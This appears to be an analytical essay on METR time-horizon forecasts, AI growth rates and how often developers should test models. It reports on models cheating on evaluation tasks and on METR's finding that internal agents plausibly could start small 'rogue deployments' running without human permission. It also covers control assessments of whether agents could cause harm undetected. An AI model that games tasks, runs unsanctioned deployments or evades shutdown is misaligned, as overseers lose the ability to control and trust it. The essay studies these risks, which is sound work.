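METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its results page on 10 April 2026. According to Smith, writing with AI for the website gentic.news, the model's 50% horizon was about 5.7 hours under the standard method, which counts cheating as failure. It was apparently about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure is less than half of METR's worst case, and the second is just below it.

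Aigazine, another weak source, reports a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR had added in February. That figure seems to predate the correction of 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The two OpenAI models may therefore have had about the same horizon.

METR made the forecast on its old suite but measured GPT-5.4 on the new one, which makes the comparison less direct. Switching to the new suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the worst case by the same percentages gives 20.8 or 14.9 hours, and allowing for the March correction could reduce the lower figure to about 12 hours. GPT-5.4's standard result is well below all three figures, but its result with cheating counted as success is above the 12-hour figure.

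The change of suite also affects how fast OpenAI seems to have progressed. The published horizon slightly more than doubled from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. If the older model's horizon were 55% longer when measured on the new suite, the increase would be only 1.4-fold.

So the forecast held for the OpenAI models that METR measured and scored in its usual way. This is only mild support for the method, since a bound at the 97.5th percentile should hold nearly every time. METR published no horizon for GPT-5.5, and the forecast was also meant to cover unreleased models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended so much on how cheating was treated that it could not confirm or refute a forecast.

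A forecast for one company is also a poor guide to its competitors. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A regulator that applied the OpenAI forecast to the whole industry would have seen it exceeded within six months, unless the change of suite accounted for the higher results.

### How much growth should a developer allow for?

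Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but thought growth might have sped up since 2024. METR reported three doubling times on its new suite, each for a trend with a different starting point. The table shows how much horizons would grow between tests at each rate.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
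|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |

Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants no model to pass a 40-hour threshold between tests. It would have to act at a measured horizon of 21 hours on the slowest trend, 15 hours on the middle one and under 10 hours on the fastest. These figures allow only for growth between tests, so any safety factor for measurement error or weak elicitation would lower them further.

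The choice of tasks affects the allowance as well as the score. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means growth of 3.2 times in six months instead of 4.1. METR estimated both rates before the March correction, which probably lowers the estimate of recent growth slightly. METR has since changed its suite again, for the update by Kinniment and colleagues, so a developer extending the older trend will have to check that the new results are comparable.

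A trend that starts in 2024 depends on fewer models than a longer one, but it better reflects current methods, because much of the longer trend's data comes from models that nobody would build today. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the new suite, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total.

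In cybersecurity, AISI had the opposite experience. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then cut this to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded even the faster trend. That revision alone raises the allowance for six months of progress from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.4. For a danger threshold, it seems wise to use the fastest trend that fits recent models, at least until several new models have fallen below it.

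#### Four curves that fit the same data

All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. Moss, who questioned METR's 80% horizons, also tested this assumption. He fitted four different curves of ability over time to METR's data. The curves predicted the existing results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when models would reach a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

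| Growth in ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, meaning a constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic, with steadily faster growth | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
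| Saturating, with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a certain date. The data hardly changed the date he had assumed, so they contain almost no information about it.

Someone from METR's side replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the constant doubling time or a power law with slightly faster growth. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. He warned that all his intervals are too narrow, because he treated the recorded human times as exact.

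This objection is serious for long forecasts but much weaker for short ones. Suppose horizons double in 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Horizons would grow 2.7-fold in six months, compared with 2.6-fold if the doubling time were constant. Over two years, they would grow about 210-fold instead of 48-fold. A developer that retests twice a year can mostly ignore whether growth is accelerating, as long as its estimate of the current doubling time is right.

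But a smooth curve does not allow for a sudden jump. METR excluded exceptional breakthroughs and unusually large increases in compute from its forecast, and noted that it had been making forward-looking projections for only about eight months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is more pessimistic and considers it hard to bound risk confidently even over months.

### Testing sooner, or when something changes

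The simplest way to rely less on a forecast is to test more often. On the fastest trend, testing every three months instead of every six reduces the allowance for growth from a factor of 4.1 to 2.0. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, but this delay is tolerable because horizons on that trend grow by only about 12% in two weeks. Staff time is a bigger constraint, and was Anthropic's reason for lengthening the interval between its own tests.

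A developer could instead test whenever compute has grown by a fixed factor, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to do. A large increase in scale would then lead to a test even if none was due on the calendar. But a developer who tracks only training compute can miss other kinds of progress. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. A developer using a compute trigger would have tested at the usual pace while capability grew almost twice as much between tests.

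Effective compute should reflect some of this progress, but the developer has to estimate the adjustment for better algorithms and may notice only later that algorithms have been improving faster than it estimated.

#### Waiting for a break in the trend

A developer can also watch for acceleration and bring the next test forward when it appears. Noticing it quickly matters because, if the rate of progress doubled, a year's growth would happen in six months. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days, they would grow by a factor of 6.9 in those six months, but the developer would have allowed for only 2.6.

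Anthropic's experience suggests that such a trigger can fire late. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic said external testing was consistent with this.

In its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation (2026), METR, one of the external testers, considered whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved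 the final text.

Six weeks later, after a much deeper investigation, METR was less reassured. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Part of the difference comes from which models the testers count. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are included. An outsider who watches public benchmarks would therefore notice a break in the trend late, if at all.

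Statistical noise adds to the delay. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so even after METR's investigation it was unclear whether progress had doubled on this measure. A trigger set at 1.5 would fire earlier, and a false alarm would require only another round of tests.

### Assessing the company instead of each release

METR has moved towards periodic assessments of everything a company uses internally. Its pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing a single model at release.

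METR concluded from the pilot that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR warned that this conclusion might not hold for long, because it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

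METR has since published a proposal for how developers could work with it on such assessments. The proposal has three parts:

- **Alignment:** study the developer's internal incidents, and check whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** find out whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI R&D acceleration:** measure how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

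Testing internal models directly replaces guesses about how far they are ahead of public ones, such as METR's 60-day shift. Measuring the acceleration gives a current growth rate for the next forecast. Information about incidents and monitoring lets evaluators judge risk without relying entirely on a time horizon, which is useful now that the leading models are near the top of METR's suite.

The main weakness is that the developer controls the evidence. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to METR's conclusions, but could not publish the redacted material. According to Zvi, the redactions in METR's report on acceleration included its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the current growth rate is likely to continue.

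Developers also train new models while a thorough assessment is under way. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date the review covers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training two newer internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow by a factor of 1.8 in 113 days, so a judgement that left a twofold margin in July would have had almost none left when METR published it.
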